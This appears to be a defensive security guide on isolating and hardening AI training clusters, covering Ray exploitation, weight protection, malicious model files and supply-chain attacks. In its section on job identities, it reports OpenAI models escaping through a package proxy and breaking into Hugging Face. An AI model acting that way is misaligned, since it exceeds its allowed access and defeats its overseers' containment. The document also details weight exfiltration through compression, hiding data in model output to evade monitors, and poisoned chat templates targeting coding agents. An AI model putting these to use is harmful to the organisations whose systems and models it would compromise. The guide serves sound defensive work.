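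The separation is not complete because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. After July, OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI later had AI agents attack its own environment, they found flaws in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access. Because these connections belong to the platform and not to any job, operators tend to leave them off the list of egress routes.

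OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's aim that compromising a single job or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. The example organisation can adopt this aim without OpenAI's budget, because its main training run needs no outside connection and most of its other jobs need only packages and data, which it can bring in before they start.

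### How a job gets its packages and data

Suppose a researcher on team A wants to fine-tune a public model with a new Python package and a public dataset. The work goes as follows:

1. The researcher requests the package and the dataset from a web form in the access zone, giving the source and version of each.
2. A fetching server, which has internet access but accepts no connections from compute nodes, downloads the package and everything it depends on. It checks their fingerprints against published ones and scans them.
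3. The fetching server copies the approved files to the internal mirror, which has no route to the internet. The mirror can't fetch a missing package on demand.
4. A transfer server downloads the dataset and the public model from their named sources and places them in team A's storage.
5. The job starts. Its package installer points to the mirror, its container image comes from the internal registry, and it reads the data from storage.
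6. The job sends its logs and measurements to a collector inside the cluster. If an outside service needs them, a separate server sends them on.

Separating the fetching server from the mirror is the main safeguard. An attacker who takes over the mirror from inside a job gains a machine with no outbound internet access, and would have to exploit another flaw to reach the fetching server. Jobs should also have read-only access to the mirror, or one tenant could plant a package for another to install.

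If the fetching server runs only once a night, a researcher who forgets a package loses a day and will look for a way around the rule. Copying packages every hour and automatically approving popular ones that pass the checks removes most of that temptation. The checks won't catch every malicious package, but one that gets through will run in a job that can't send out the data it steals.

Internal DNS servers should answer only for the cluster's own names. Jobs don't need to look up outside names because the proxy does that for the few destinations on the list.

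### Draft policy clauses and test

Each cluster network carries only the traffic listed for it in the asset register. Tenants can't administer the switches, hypervisors or network cards that enforce this list. Tenants who aren't allowed to see one another's data must not share an RDMA partition or an NVLink domain.

> Jobs may not reach the internet, external DNS servers or the node's cloud metadata credentials. The security lead may approve an exception for a named destination, with an owner and an expiry date, but not for jobs in which a model can run code or use tools. Contractors who run the organisation's models follow the same rules.

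To test the first clause, an assessor with root on a training node tries to reach a BMC, another node over the storage network, and the administration page of a fabric switch. The assessor then connects the spare node to an unused fabric port and tries to open an RDMA connection to a training node. If the fabric is InfiniBand, the assessor also tries to change the spare node's partition list without the management key. Every attempt should fail. On the node that team C shares, the assessor compares the NVLink domains with the scheduler's labels.

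To test the second clause, the assessor submits an ordinary job that tries to reach a test server on the internet directly, through the proxy and through the package mirror, over both IPv4 and IPv6. The job also requests credentials from the metadata address and looks up a random name in a domain that the assessor owns. The assessor has to check that domain's authoritative DNS server for the query, because the job may receive an error even though the data has already left. The cluster fails the test if the job reaches the test server by any route, the query arrives or the job obtains a credential for the node.

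The platform team should automate this second test and run it after every network change. The team should also run it inside the test environment, including a contractor's, before each job in which a model can execute code.

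## Securing the job platform: schedulers, notebooks and service accounts

A job with no internet access can still read every file its account can open and use every GPU the scheduler allocates to it. Its access to files and GPUs depends on the job platform, which consists of the scheduler, the notebooks and experiment trackers used with it, and the accounts that jobs run under.

### Permission to submit a job is permission to run code

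A scheduler runs whole programs without checking what they do, so anyone who is allowed to submit a job to a node can run any code there. Refusing that person a login to the node makes little difference, because the job script can contain the same commands. Database access is easier to limit, because queries use a restricted language and an administrator can let someone read only one table.

Schedulers differ in the rights they give to that code. Slurm starts a job under the submitter's own Linux account, so ordinary file permissions still apply. Kubernetes starts a pod (one or more containers) under a service account, an identity for software. Anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) can normally run them under any service account in that namespace and so gain that account's rights.

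Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, doesn't separate its users at all. It often runs inside a Slurm or Kubernetes job, as a second scheduler. Its head node serves a dashboard and a job interface on port 8265, and for years anyone who could send a web request to that port could run commands on the cluster. According to Ray's *Security* page, the software runs whatever code it receives, whether a tuning experiment or a rootkit (malware that hides inside an operating system).

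### The first ShadowRay campaign

In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login on the job interface. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 and still marks it as disputed because Anyscale doesn't consider it a flaw.

Attackers were already using it. Oligo Security, which named the attacks ShadowRay, traced the oldest one to 5 September 2023 and made the campaign public in March 2024. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them running cryptocurrency miners or giving the attackers a remote command line.

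Besides the miners, Oligo found exposed production database passwords, private SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and the model-sharing site Hugging Face on the same machines. Many were in environment variables, where any code in the job could read them. An attacker with a Hugging Face token could replace a company's published model with a poisoned one.

Many vulnerability scanners skip disputed flaws, so an organisation could scan its cluster every week and never learn of this one. Oligo estimated in March 2024 that thousands of servers were exposed, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts that month.

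### ShadowRay 2.0

A different group began using the same flaw, possibly as early as September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes this campaign, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025. By then more than 200,000 Ray servers were visible on the internet. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only some of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on exposure than a count of victims.

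The attack went as follows:

1. The attackers sent a small job to Ray servers across the internet. All it did was contact an address that the attackers were watching, so any server that made contact had run the job.
2. A second job counted the cluster's processors and GPUs. Other jobs searched for cloud credentials. When a command failed, Ray's own job log showed the attackers why, and they corrected it. Comments in the code suggest that an AI model wrote much of it.
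3. The attackers asked Ray for a list of working nodes and used a normal scheduling option, which ties a task to a particular node, to start their program on every one. They needed no further flaw or password.
4. On each machine, a timed task downloaded new instructions every 15 minutes. The attackers also added their own SSH key to the administrator's account.
5. The takeover job requested about 60% of the cluster's processors and GPUs. This left enough for the owner's work to continue, so the theft was harder to notice.

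On one cluster of A100s, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute the difference to a hidden miner running as a subprocess. An operator relying on the dashboard would have thought the machine was idle, so monitoring has to measure GPU use independently of Ray.

Taking down the attackers' accounts achieved little. GitLab removed their code on 5 November, and they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. After GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

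One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere had a network drive containing a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. The example organisation's nodes also mount shared storage, so it could lose the model as well as GPU time in a similar intrusion.

Other criminals now target Ray too. The Hacker News' *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (2026) describes a worm, first seen around 25 December 2025, that looks for exposed Ray dashboards and Kubernetes interfaces. Inside a Kubernetes cluster, it collects credentials, then places a privileged pod with access to the host's files on every node.

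### The dispute over Ray's missing login

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run code for remote users. It holds that anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the security boundary, so the missing login gives them no additional power. In the company's view, firewalls and separate networks should enforce that boundary from outside Ray. Anyscale had not added a login because it feared users would rely on it too much and neglect network security, but it promised to add one as an extra layer.

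Critics answer that people don't deploy Ray that way. Oligo pointed out that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged users to open the dashboard on all network interfaces, and that many AI specialists had never heard of the job interface. Lumelsky and Elbaz add that defenders have no fixed version to install when a flaw is disputed.

A later flaw also weakened the argument for relying on the network for security. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where only local programs should be able to reach it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains how a malicious web page could get around this in Firefox or Safari by making the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray dashboard as the same site, then sending Ray a command. A firewall at the network's edge would not have stopped the request because it came from inside the boundary. Ray 2.52 fixed the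 flaw in November 2025. In August 2026, CISA listed it as under attack and gave federal agencies three days to act.

Ray 2.52 also introduced token authentication, which requires every node and user of a Ray cluster to present a shared secret. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described it as on unless users opted out, but it shipped switched off. The security company VulnCheck reported that default as a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.3. The resulting CVE entry lasted less than a week. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the CVE programme rejected it because the default was not a flaw under the vendor's own security model.

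Ray's default has since moved towards the critics' position. According to its documentation, token authentication is on by default for most new local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. From version 2.55, operators running Ray on Kubernetes can also control access to it using each user's Kubernetes roles.

Anyscale was right that a login would not make Ray safe for several tenants to share. All users of a Ray cluster hold the same token, which never expires and by default is stored in a file and sent over the network unencrypted. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs from one another, and according to its documentation, operators should run separate clusters for work that must stay apart. The critics had a good case against the default, though, because operators exposed Ray to the internet despite a warning in the documentation. A required token would have stopped the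 first step of ShadowRay 2.0 on every server that had one.

Operators should therefore use both, as Red Hat does in OpenShift AI 3.0. The platform blocks traffic from outside each Ray cluster, uses certificates to authenticate and encrypt traffic inside it, and requires a platform login to open the dashboard.

In the example cluster, teams A and B should each have their own Ray cluster, which starts and ends with the job that needs it. The dashboard should accept connections only from its own node, and researchers can reach it through an encrypted tunnel from the login node. The platform team should also prepare for the upgrade to Ray 2.61, after which a cluster without a token will refuse to start. The quickest fix will be to switch authentication off, so doing that should require a written exception.

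### Identities for people and jobs

People should sign in to the scheduler, the notebooks and the experiment tracker through single sign-on, using one company account with a second factor. When a researcher leaves, closing that account ends their access to all three, whereas separate passwords tend to keep working.

Jobs need their own identities because they often outlast the researcher's session. The usual shortcut is to paste a cloud key into a notebook or an environment variable. That key normally works until someone revokes it, and if a team shares it, nobody can tell from the logs who used it.

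Criminals now collect these keys automatically. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes malware that steals Kubernetes service account tokens, as well as cloud keys from environment variables and configuration files. The operator's control panel showed 3,811 unique AWS keys in July, though other figures on the panel contradict one another.

A training job can use a short-lived credential instead of a stored key. When the job starts, the scheduler confirms its identity to an identity service, which issues a credential valid for one hour. The credential lets the job read its dataset and write to its own checkpoint folder. The platform renews the credential every hour until the job ends. Most cloud providers can exchange a Kubernetes service account token for temporary credentials in this way, but Slurm clusters usually need additional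 software.

Credential expiry does little against an intruder who is still inside the job, because the intruder can use each new credential as it arrives. The OpenAI models that escaped through a package proxy in July 2026 then broke into Hugging Face. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* describes how a malicious dataset let them read local files, including secrets, and then run code in one Kubernetes pod that processed datasets. From there they collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved between clusters, taking about 17,600 actions over roughly four days. Hourly expiry would have been too slow to contain them. A pod whose identity could only read incoming datasets and write processed ones would have given them much less access.

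Platforms often start with far wider permissions than a job needs. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* quotes a warning from the security company Bishop Fox that an attacker could obtain "highly privileged" credentials from Ray installations on AWS. In the first ShadowRay campaign, Oligo found that a KubeRay operator, the program that creates Ray clusters on Kubernetes, had Kubernetes administrator rights. The operator has to create pods, but administrator rights would also let an attacker who took it over read every secret in the cluster.

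Managed machine learning platforms have the same weakness in a less visible form. A user who starts a training job or notebook selects a service account for it, and the code runs with that account's rights. If a researcher can't change the model registry directly but may start jobs under an account that can, the researcher can change the registry by submitting a job. Administrators therefore have to restrict which accounts each person may attach to a job, as well as what each account may do.

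| Identity | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's notebook | Read team A's data, write to its scratch folder | Use the model registry or start jobs for other teams |
| Main training run | Read its dataset, write its own checkpoints | Read other runs or delete old checkpoints |
| Serving | Read approved model versions | Write to any model storage |
| Outside customer's job | Use the customer's own storage | Reach any of the organisation's data |
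| Program that creates Ray clusters | Create pods in the namespaces that use Ray | Read secrets or create pods elsewhere |

A separate process should delete old checkpoints, so that someone who takes over the training run can't destroy the earlier copies.

### Defaults to change on each platform

The rules for the scheduler should also cover notebooks and experiment trackers. A notebook lets its user run code on a node and usually open a command line there. *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes a campaign that installed cryptominers through notebooks left open to the internet. An experiment tracker stores the settings and results of each run, which can include passwords passed on the command line.

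| Platform | Default or common setting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Each pod receives a service account token, and a namespace without a security policy admits privileged pods | Withhold the token from jobs that don't use the Kubernetes interface; reject privileged pods and access to host files |
| Slurm | Users can see one another's jobs, and a job may open GPUs it didn't request | Hide other users' jobs; turn on device limits |
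| Jupyter | It asks for a token, but users can turn this off; idle servers keep running | Put single sign-on in front; give each user a separate server; stop it after a few idle hours |
| Experiment trackers such as MLflow | Self-hosted ones have often started without a login | Require single sign-on; separate projects by team; scan entries for keys |

The Kubernetes token needs the most attention because few training jobs use it and NadMesh searches for it. BestHub's *Securing Ray Clusters on Alibaba Cloud ACK* recommends creating a separate service account for each Ray cluster and disabling the token if the cluster doesn't need it. On Slurm, home directories are a bigger weakness because they are usually on shared storage, so every job a researcher runs can read any key that researcher has saved there, including the Ray token.

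### Quotas and the price of stolen GPU time

Most operators set GPU quotas to prevent disputes between teams. A fixed quota also limits how many GPUs a thief can use with a stolen account. Many clusters rely instead on fair-share rules, which decide whose jobs run first when several people are waiting. At night, when nobody is waiting, a thief's job can take every idle GPU without breaking any rule.

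Lumelsky and Elbaz give only one GPU price, $3 to $4 an hour for a rented A100. The table applies that price to a week of theft from the example cluster.

| What the thief uses for a week | GPU-hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of all 512 GPUs, as in ShadowRay 2.0 | 51,600 | $155,000–206,000 |
| Idle time on the 8 shared nodes, if they are idle 40% of the time | 4,300 | $12,900–17,200 |
| Team A's account, with a ceiling of 6 GPUs at once | 1,008 | $3,000–4,000 |
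| The same account, with a budget of 300 GPU-hours a week as well | 300 | $900–1,200 |

These values are probably low for late 2026. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reported a 38% jump in GPU rental costs. If A100 prices rose as much, the idle time alone would be worth $17,800 to $23,700. For an organisation that owns its cluster, the figures are income the hours could have earned, and the extra cash cost is mainly electricity.

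Stealing computing capacity from the training nodes would cost the organisation far more than the thief gains. Because the 448 GPUs run in sync, a cryptocurrency miner that took half the capacity of one GPU could slow the whole run to half speed. That would lose 224 GPU-hours an hour, worth $672 to $896. The training team would probably notice within a day, but might spend that day looking for a faulty GPU.

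A ceiling on the number of GPUs limits the damage a thief can do in the first night, and a weekly budget stops one who uses a single GPU for months. Team A will sometimes need more than 300 hours, so a manager should be able to raise the budget for a fixed period if they record the reason.

On Kubernetes, the Kueue queueing system can enforce GPU quotas for each team. *Smarter GPU sharing* (Ramamanohara, 2026) describes combining Kueue with a newer way of assigning devices to jobs, so that it counts the GPUs themselves accurately. Kueue can also let one team borrow another's unused quota. This keeps the hardware busy but lets a team exceed its own quota when nobody is monitoring use, so the operator should limit borrowing too. On Slurm, quotas have no effect until an administrator turns on enforcement.

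Scheduler quotas apply only to jobs that go through the scheduler. An intruder with root on a node can start a miner directly, and one with the organisation's cloud keys can rent new machines outside the cluster. An organisation that rents its hardware should therefore also ask the provider for a hard limit on the account, because a spending alert may not arrive until the theft has gone on for a weekend.

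### Draft policy clauses and test

> Each job runs under its own identity, which can reach only the data and services the job needs. The identity expires within an hour unless the platform renews it. Nobody stores long-lived cloud keys in notebooks, job scripts, container images or experiment trackers.

> Only people who have signed in through single sign-on, and automated pipelines that the security lead has approved, may submit jobs or open notebooks. Tenants do not share a Ray cluster, and every Ray cluster requires authentication. The scheduler enforces a GPU limit and a weekly GPU-hour limit for each tenant.

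To test the first clause, an assessor submits a job as a member of team A. The job lists its environment variables, searches the home directory for keys, and tries to open team C's data and the model registry. It should find no long-lived key, and both attempts should fail. The assessor then copies the job's credential, ends the job, waits an hour and tries the copy from another machine. The assessor also searches saved notebooks and tracker entries for text formatted like the cloud provider's keys, and should find none.

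For the second clause, the assessor checks every node for open Ray job interfaces, including on ports other than 8265, and sends a harmless job without a token to each interface found. Every interface should reject the job. Team A's token should not work on team B's cluster. The assessor also submits a seven-GPU job for team A while the spare node is empty. The scheduler should reject the job or leave it in the queue, even though the GPUs are free.

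## Protecting weights, checkpoints and imported model files

A job's identity limits which model files the job can open only if someone has set an access rule for each copy. The example organisation's 70-billion-parameter model exists in several places, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. Researchers also bring in model files from strangers, and loading one of these can run hostile code on a node.

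### A rule for every copy

| Where the weights are | Access | Encryption | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and main memory | The job's own processes; no command line on serving nodes without a second person's approval | Only with confidential computing | When the job ends |
| Local disks of nodes | The job that wrote the files | A disk key that the node loses when it restarts | When the job ends or the version leaves service |
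| Scratch storage (checkpoints) | The training run that wrote them; people only on request | One key per training run | Keep the last day's, and one from each earlier day |
| Backups | The restore process, after two people approve | A separate key, held outside the cluster | 30 days after the finished model enters the registry |
| Model registry | Serving may read approved versions; only the release process may write | A key that the key service releases to checked nodes | When the organisation retires the version |

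Most storage systems encrypt their disks by default. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not if someone takes over a node, because the storage system decrypts the files for any node allowed to read them. The training program should therefore encrypt each checkpoint itself before writing it. If one processor core encrypts 5 gigabytes per second, each of the 56 nodes can encrypt its 18-gigabyte share of a checkpoint in under four seconds. That is a small delay once an hour, unlike the slowdown from encrypting the compute fabric.

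Giving each run its own key also simplifies deletion, because destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including copies nobody registered.

The weights have to be readable in GPU memory while the model runs. Without confidential computing, anyone with root on a serving node can copy them. Rowhammer attacks have also read weights from GPU memory. Google Cloud recommends strict limits on debugging tools, command-line access inside containers and remote logins to nodes. It also notes that confidential computing doesn't stop an authorised user with access to the node.

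### Why checkpoints get the least protection

Organisations probably leave checkpoints unprotected more often than other copies of the weights, because checkpoints appear automatically on scratch storage. All 56 nodes need access to that storage, and researchers often ask for access too, to test how training is going. Failed and abandoned runs leave checkpoints with no obvious owner. Google Cloud's advice on protecting weights doesn't cover checkpoints.

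A checkpoint from day 28 of a 30-day training run is likely to be almost as capable as the finished model, and a thief needs to copy only its 140 gigabytes of weights, not the optimiser's data.

The deletion rule in the table would leave 53 checkpoints at the end of the run instead of 720. Checkpoints also need protection against changes, because the training program loads the latest one after every restart, and all 56 nodes would load an altered file. Authenticated encryption prevents this without a separate check, because it makes the program reject a file that has changed.

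### How long a theft takes

How long a thief needs to steal the model depends on the size of the copy and how fast data can leave the cluster. The first row of the table is the finished model at two bytes (16 bits) per weight, and the other rows are compressed copies of it.

| Copy of the model | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
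| 16 bits per weight | 140 GB | About 2 minutes | 3.1 hours | 140 days |
| 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 35 days |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 10 GB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 10 days |
| 0.1 bits per weight | 0.9 GB | Under 1 second | 70 seconds | 21 hours |

An egress bandwidth cap limits how much data a thief can send out of a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The cap therefore works even against attacks that nobody foresaw.

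Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes caps on outbound bandwidth that the company introduced in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying weights. Anthropic called the caps preliminary and expected them to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal weights unnoticed. To set the caps, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also improved its ability to detect attacks.

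A cap of 1 gigabyte a day can work for text output because text is small. Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a typical user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. The example organisation could serve 33,000 such users within the cap. If each user also received one image a day, the cap would cover only about 650 users.

The organisation should also apply the cap between the four serving nodes and the gateway, close to the weights. Serving nodes regularly load the whole model but send out only answers, so a large outbound flow is suspicious. Compressing the answers before they cross this link allows a tighter cap. If compression shrinks them to a quarter of their size, the organisation can serve the same users with a cap of 250 megabytes a day, and stealing the full model would take 560 days.

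### Where bandwidth caps fall short

Compression helps thieves even more, because they don't need the stolen copy to run immediately. They can compress the weights until the model barely works, copy them out, and restore performance with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

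They had less success with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per weight, although they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues suggest that 0.1 bits per weight might be enough, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. An organisation with a model of that size should plan for compressed weights of 10 gigabytes and treat 0.9 gigabytes as possible.

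Slowing down a theft gives little protection if monitoring is unlikely to detect it. Suppose monitoring has a 2% chance of detecting the copying each day. A thief who needs 140 days then has a 6% chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs 10 days has an 82% chance. Brown and colleagues assume much weaker monitoring, with a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, even the 140-day theft has an 87% chance of success.

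Checking the content of outgoing traffic slows the theft further. If the gateway passes only ordinary text, the thief has to hide the weights in the wording of the model's answers. Brown and colleagues estimate that hidden data can make up about a tenth of the text. The 10-gigabyte copy would then take at least 100 days, even if every answer went to an account the thief controlled.

Smaller models get less protection from the same cap. A 7-billion-parameter model that one of the teams has fine-tuned takes up 14 gigabytes, and an attacker could copy it out in two weeks even without compression. If the team saves only its changes to a public model, the file may be a few hundred megabytes, which the cap wouldn't delay at all, so access rules and encryption have to protect such files.

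Some legitimate transfers are far above any useful cap. The daily checkpoint backup, which is about a terabyte, should have its own route that reaches only the backup storage. The outside customer can have a higher limit for its fine-tuned models, because its virtual machine can't read the organisation's weights. For anything else, two people can approve the transfer of one named file to one destination, and the exception should end once the amount of data sent equals the file's size.

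Caps also don't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, and an administrator may raise the limit. Anthropic listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had to work on. It requires two people to authorise access to weights, which is a good rule, but both approvals should need a physical security key because otherwise one attacker with two stolen logins could give both.

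After a theft, forensic watermarks can help an organisation tell which stored copy of a model leaked, if each copy carries a different label. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, and it survived light fine-tuning. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Their other defences were weaker. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

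### How loading a model file can run code

Many model files, including most checkpoints that the PyTorch software library saves, use Python's pickle format. A pickle is not a table of numbers but a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, describe how a program loads one:

1. The loader reads an instruction that names a function, and imports the function from a Python library.
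2. It reads the values that the function needs from the file.
3. A further instruction tells it to call the function with those values.

A normal model uses these instructions to rebuild its arrays of weights. A malicious one names a function that runs system commands. The commands run during loading, before anyone has asked the model a question, and with all the rights of the job that loaded it. (Some serving software also uses pickle for messages between servers.)

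By default, PyTorch now loads files in a restricted mode that refuses any function not on a short approved list. Some legitimate models need other functions, so their makers tell users to turn the restriction off, and attackers can give users the same instruction.

Pradhan and colleagues tested four scanners and PyTorch's restricted mode on 3,000 malicious files they had built and 3,000 popular files they assumed were harmless.

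| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for functions known to be dangerous | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for functions known to be dangerous | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Flags functions not known to be safe | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Refuses functions not on its list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

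Python has many dangerous functions, and a scanner that looks for them misses any that its makers haven't thought of. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identifies 133 functions that an attacker could use, 89% of which got past even the best scanner. It also lists 22 ways in which five common AI frameworks load pickle files, of which existing scanners missed 19. Fickling avoids this problem, but it flags 94% of harmless files, so staff learn to ignore its warnings.

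Scanners still have some use despite these results, since Pradhan and colleagues designed their files to evade detection and PickleScan caught all five examples of an older attack. However, a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe.

The attack that defeated PyTorch's restricted mode replaces a standard Python library on the approved list with a malicious version of the same name. Of 1,000 files that used this method, 961 got through. But the victim first has to install the replacement, usually by following the model's instructions, so an organisation can block the attack by checking packages as carefully as it checks models.

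### What safetensors removes, and what it leaves

The safetensors format stores a short header, which lists the name, size and position of each array, followed by the arrays' values. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker cannot include commands for the loader to run. This removes pickle's risk of running malicious code on loading, without relying on a scanner.

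However, a model is usually a folder of files, and safetensors covers only the weights. The folder may also contain settings, Python code and a chat template, which is the text that software wraps around each prompt. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model from November whose settings file pointed to Python code that stole credentials. If the user had set the "trust_remote_code" option, the code ran before the program read any weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about a later version, which had no weights.

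Turning that option off is necessary but has not always been enough. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for image-generating models. The library checked for custom code during one download and then used files from a second. An attacker who made the two differ could run code even with the option off. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaws in May.

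Chat templates pose a different risk because they act on the model instead of the loader. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. They used GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers that keeps the weights and the chat template in one file. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program after the end of the weights and later changed the template so that the model printed a command for unpacking it. Users who copied and ran the command infected their own computers. A second campaign targeted coding agents, which can run commands on their own.

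黃 (2026) reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, but an attacker can still poison the separate settings that control the conversation. 黃 also reports that the main attacker first offered a working model to attract downloads, and made its template malicious only on 26 November. A check on the day of the first download would have missed that change, so later updates need the same checks as new models.

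The organisation should treat every outside model as potentially hostile, because one bad file on a shared node could expose several people's work. This applies even though five repositories in 3.27 million is a tiny share and most researchers will never download any of them.

### What a signature proves

Signing lets the organisation check that a file came from a particular producer and hasn't changed since it was signed. The producer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, lists the fingerprints, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, then recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the list. Changing a single weight changes the file's fingerprint, so it no longer matches.

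Google Cloud advises operators to sign weights before adding them to the registry and to verify the signature when they deploy the model. The serving nodes in the example should load only files with a valid signature. If the organisation watermarks its copies, each one needs its own signature because the watermark changes the weights.

A signature doesn't show that the producer is honest or still controls the signing process. The October 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which programs can call many AI models, is an example of a producer losing that control. Users download the package about 23 million times a week.

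*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM's staff accidentally published in May. The staff noticed the mistake and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter an experimental system and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. That token led to two more, belonging to engineers.

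Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. Days before the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish a release. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version.

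Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for 104 minutes. It stole cloud logins, Kubernetes credentials and SSH keys, and it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the number of victims is probably lower.

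The build record for LiteLLM's container image gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", which has one more hyphen than the real "BerriAI/litellm". A customer that compared the recorded source with the expected one, instead of checking only the signature, could have rejected the image automatically. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key. Attackers now have no key to steal, but the change would not have stopped someone who controlled the release system.

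### Admitting models, images and packages

Nothing from outside should reach a team's storage, the image registry or the package mirror until it has passed through the same steps.

| Step | Outside model | Container image | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Download one exact version to isolated storage | Download by fingerprint, never by a label such as "latest" | Accept only versions at least seven days old |
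| Scan | Check the weights, settings, code and chat template | Check for known flaws, stored keys and the expected source | Check for known flaws and files that run when Python starts |
| Convert | Change pickle files to safetensors and drop unneeded code | Rebuild on an approved base image where possible | Fix the version and fingerprint of everything it depends on |
| Sign | Sign the converted files | Sign the rebuilt image | Sign the list of approved fingerprints |
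| Record | Source, version, fingerprints, approver | The same, plus the build record | The same, plus which projects use it |

The waiting period for packages would have kept the malicious LiteLLM release out of the example cluster. Without it, a fetching server that copies packages every hour could easily have picked up the release during its 104 minutes on PyPI. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the security lead should be able to admit a fix early after someone has compared it with the previous version.

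The quarantine machines should hold no credentials, because an attacker could use a compromised scanner with access to the model registry to steal the weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) links LiteLLM's first compromise of the year, in March, to a group that had also compromised Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner.

Converting a pickle file is the riskiest step because the converter has to load it. Suppose the public model that team A's researcher requested comes only as a pickle. The platform team starts a virtual machine with no network and no shared storage, converts the file there in PyTorch's restricted mode, and writes the result to an empty disk. A second, clean machine checks that the result contains only arrays with the expected names and sizes. The team then deletes the first machine, even if nothing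 looked wrong.

If the model needs its own Python code, a person has to read that code and approve it as they would a package. Conversion also doesn't detect a backdoor in the weights, such as a phrase that makes the model behave differently. Google Cloud suggests a scanner that compares the model's internal activity with a known baseline, which may reveal tampering. This works only if a trustworthy baseline exists.

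The record of origin helps an organisation find compromised software quickly. On the day of the LiteLLM compromise, an organisation with such a record could have found out in minutes whether any of its images contained version 1.107.0, instead of having to search every image and virtual machine on the cluster.

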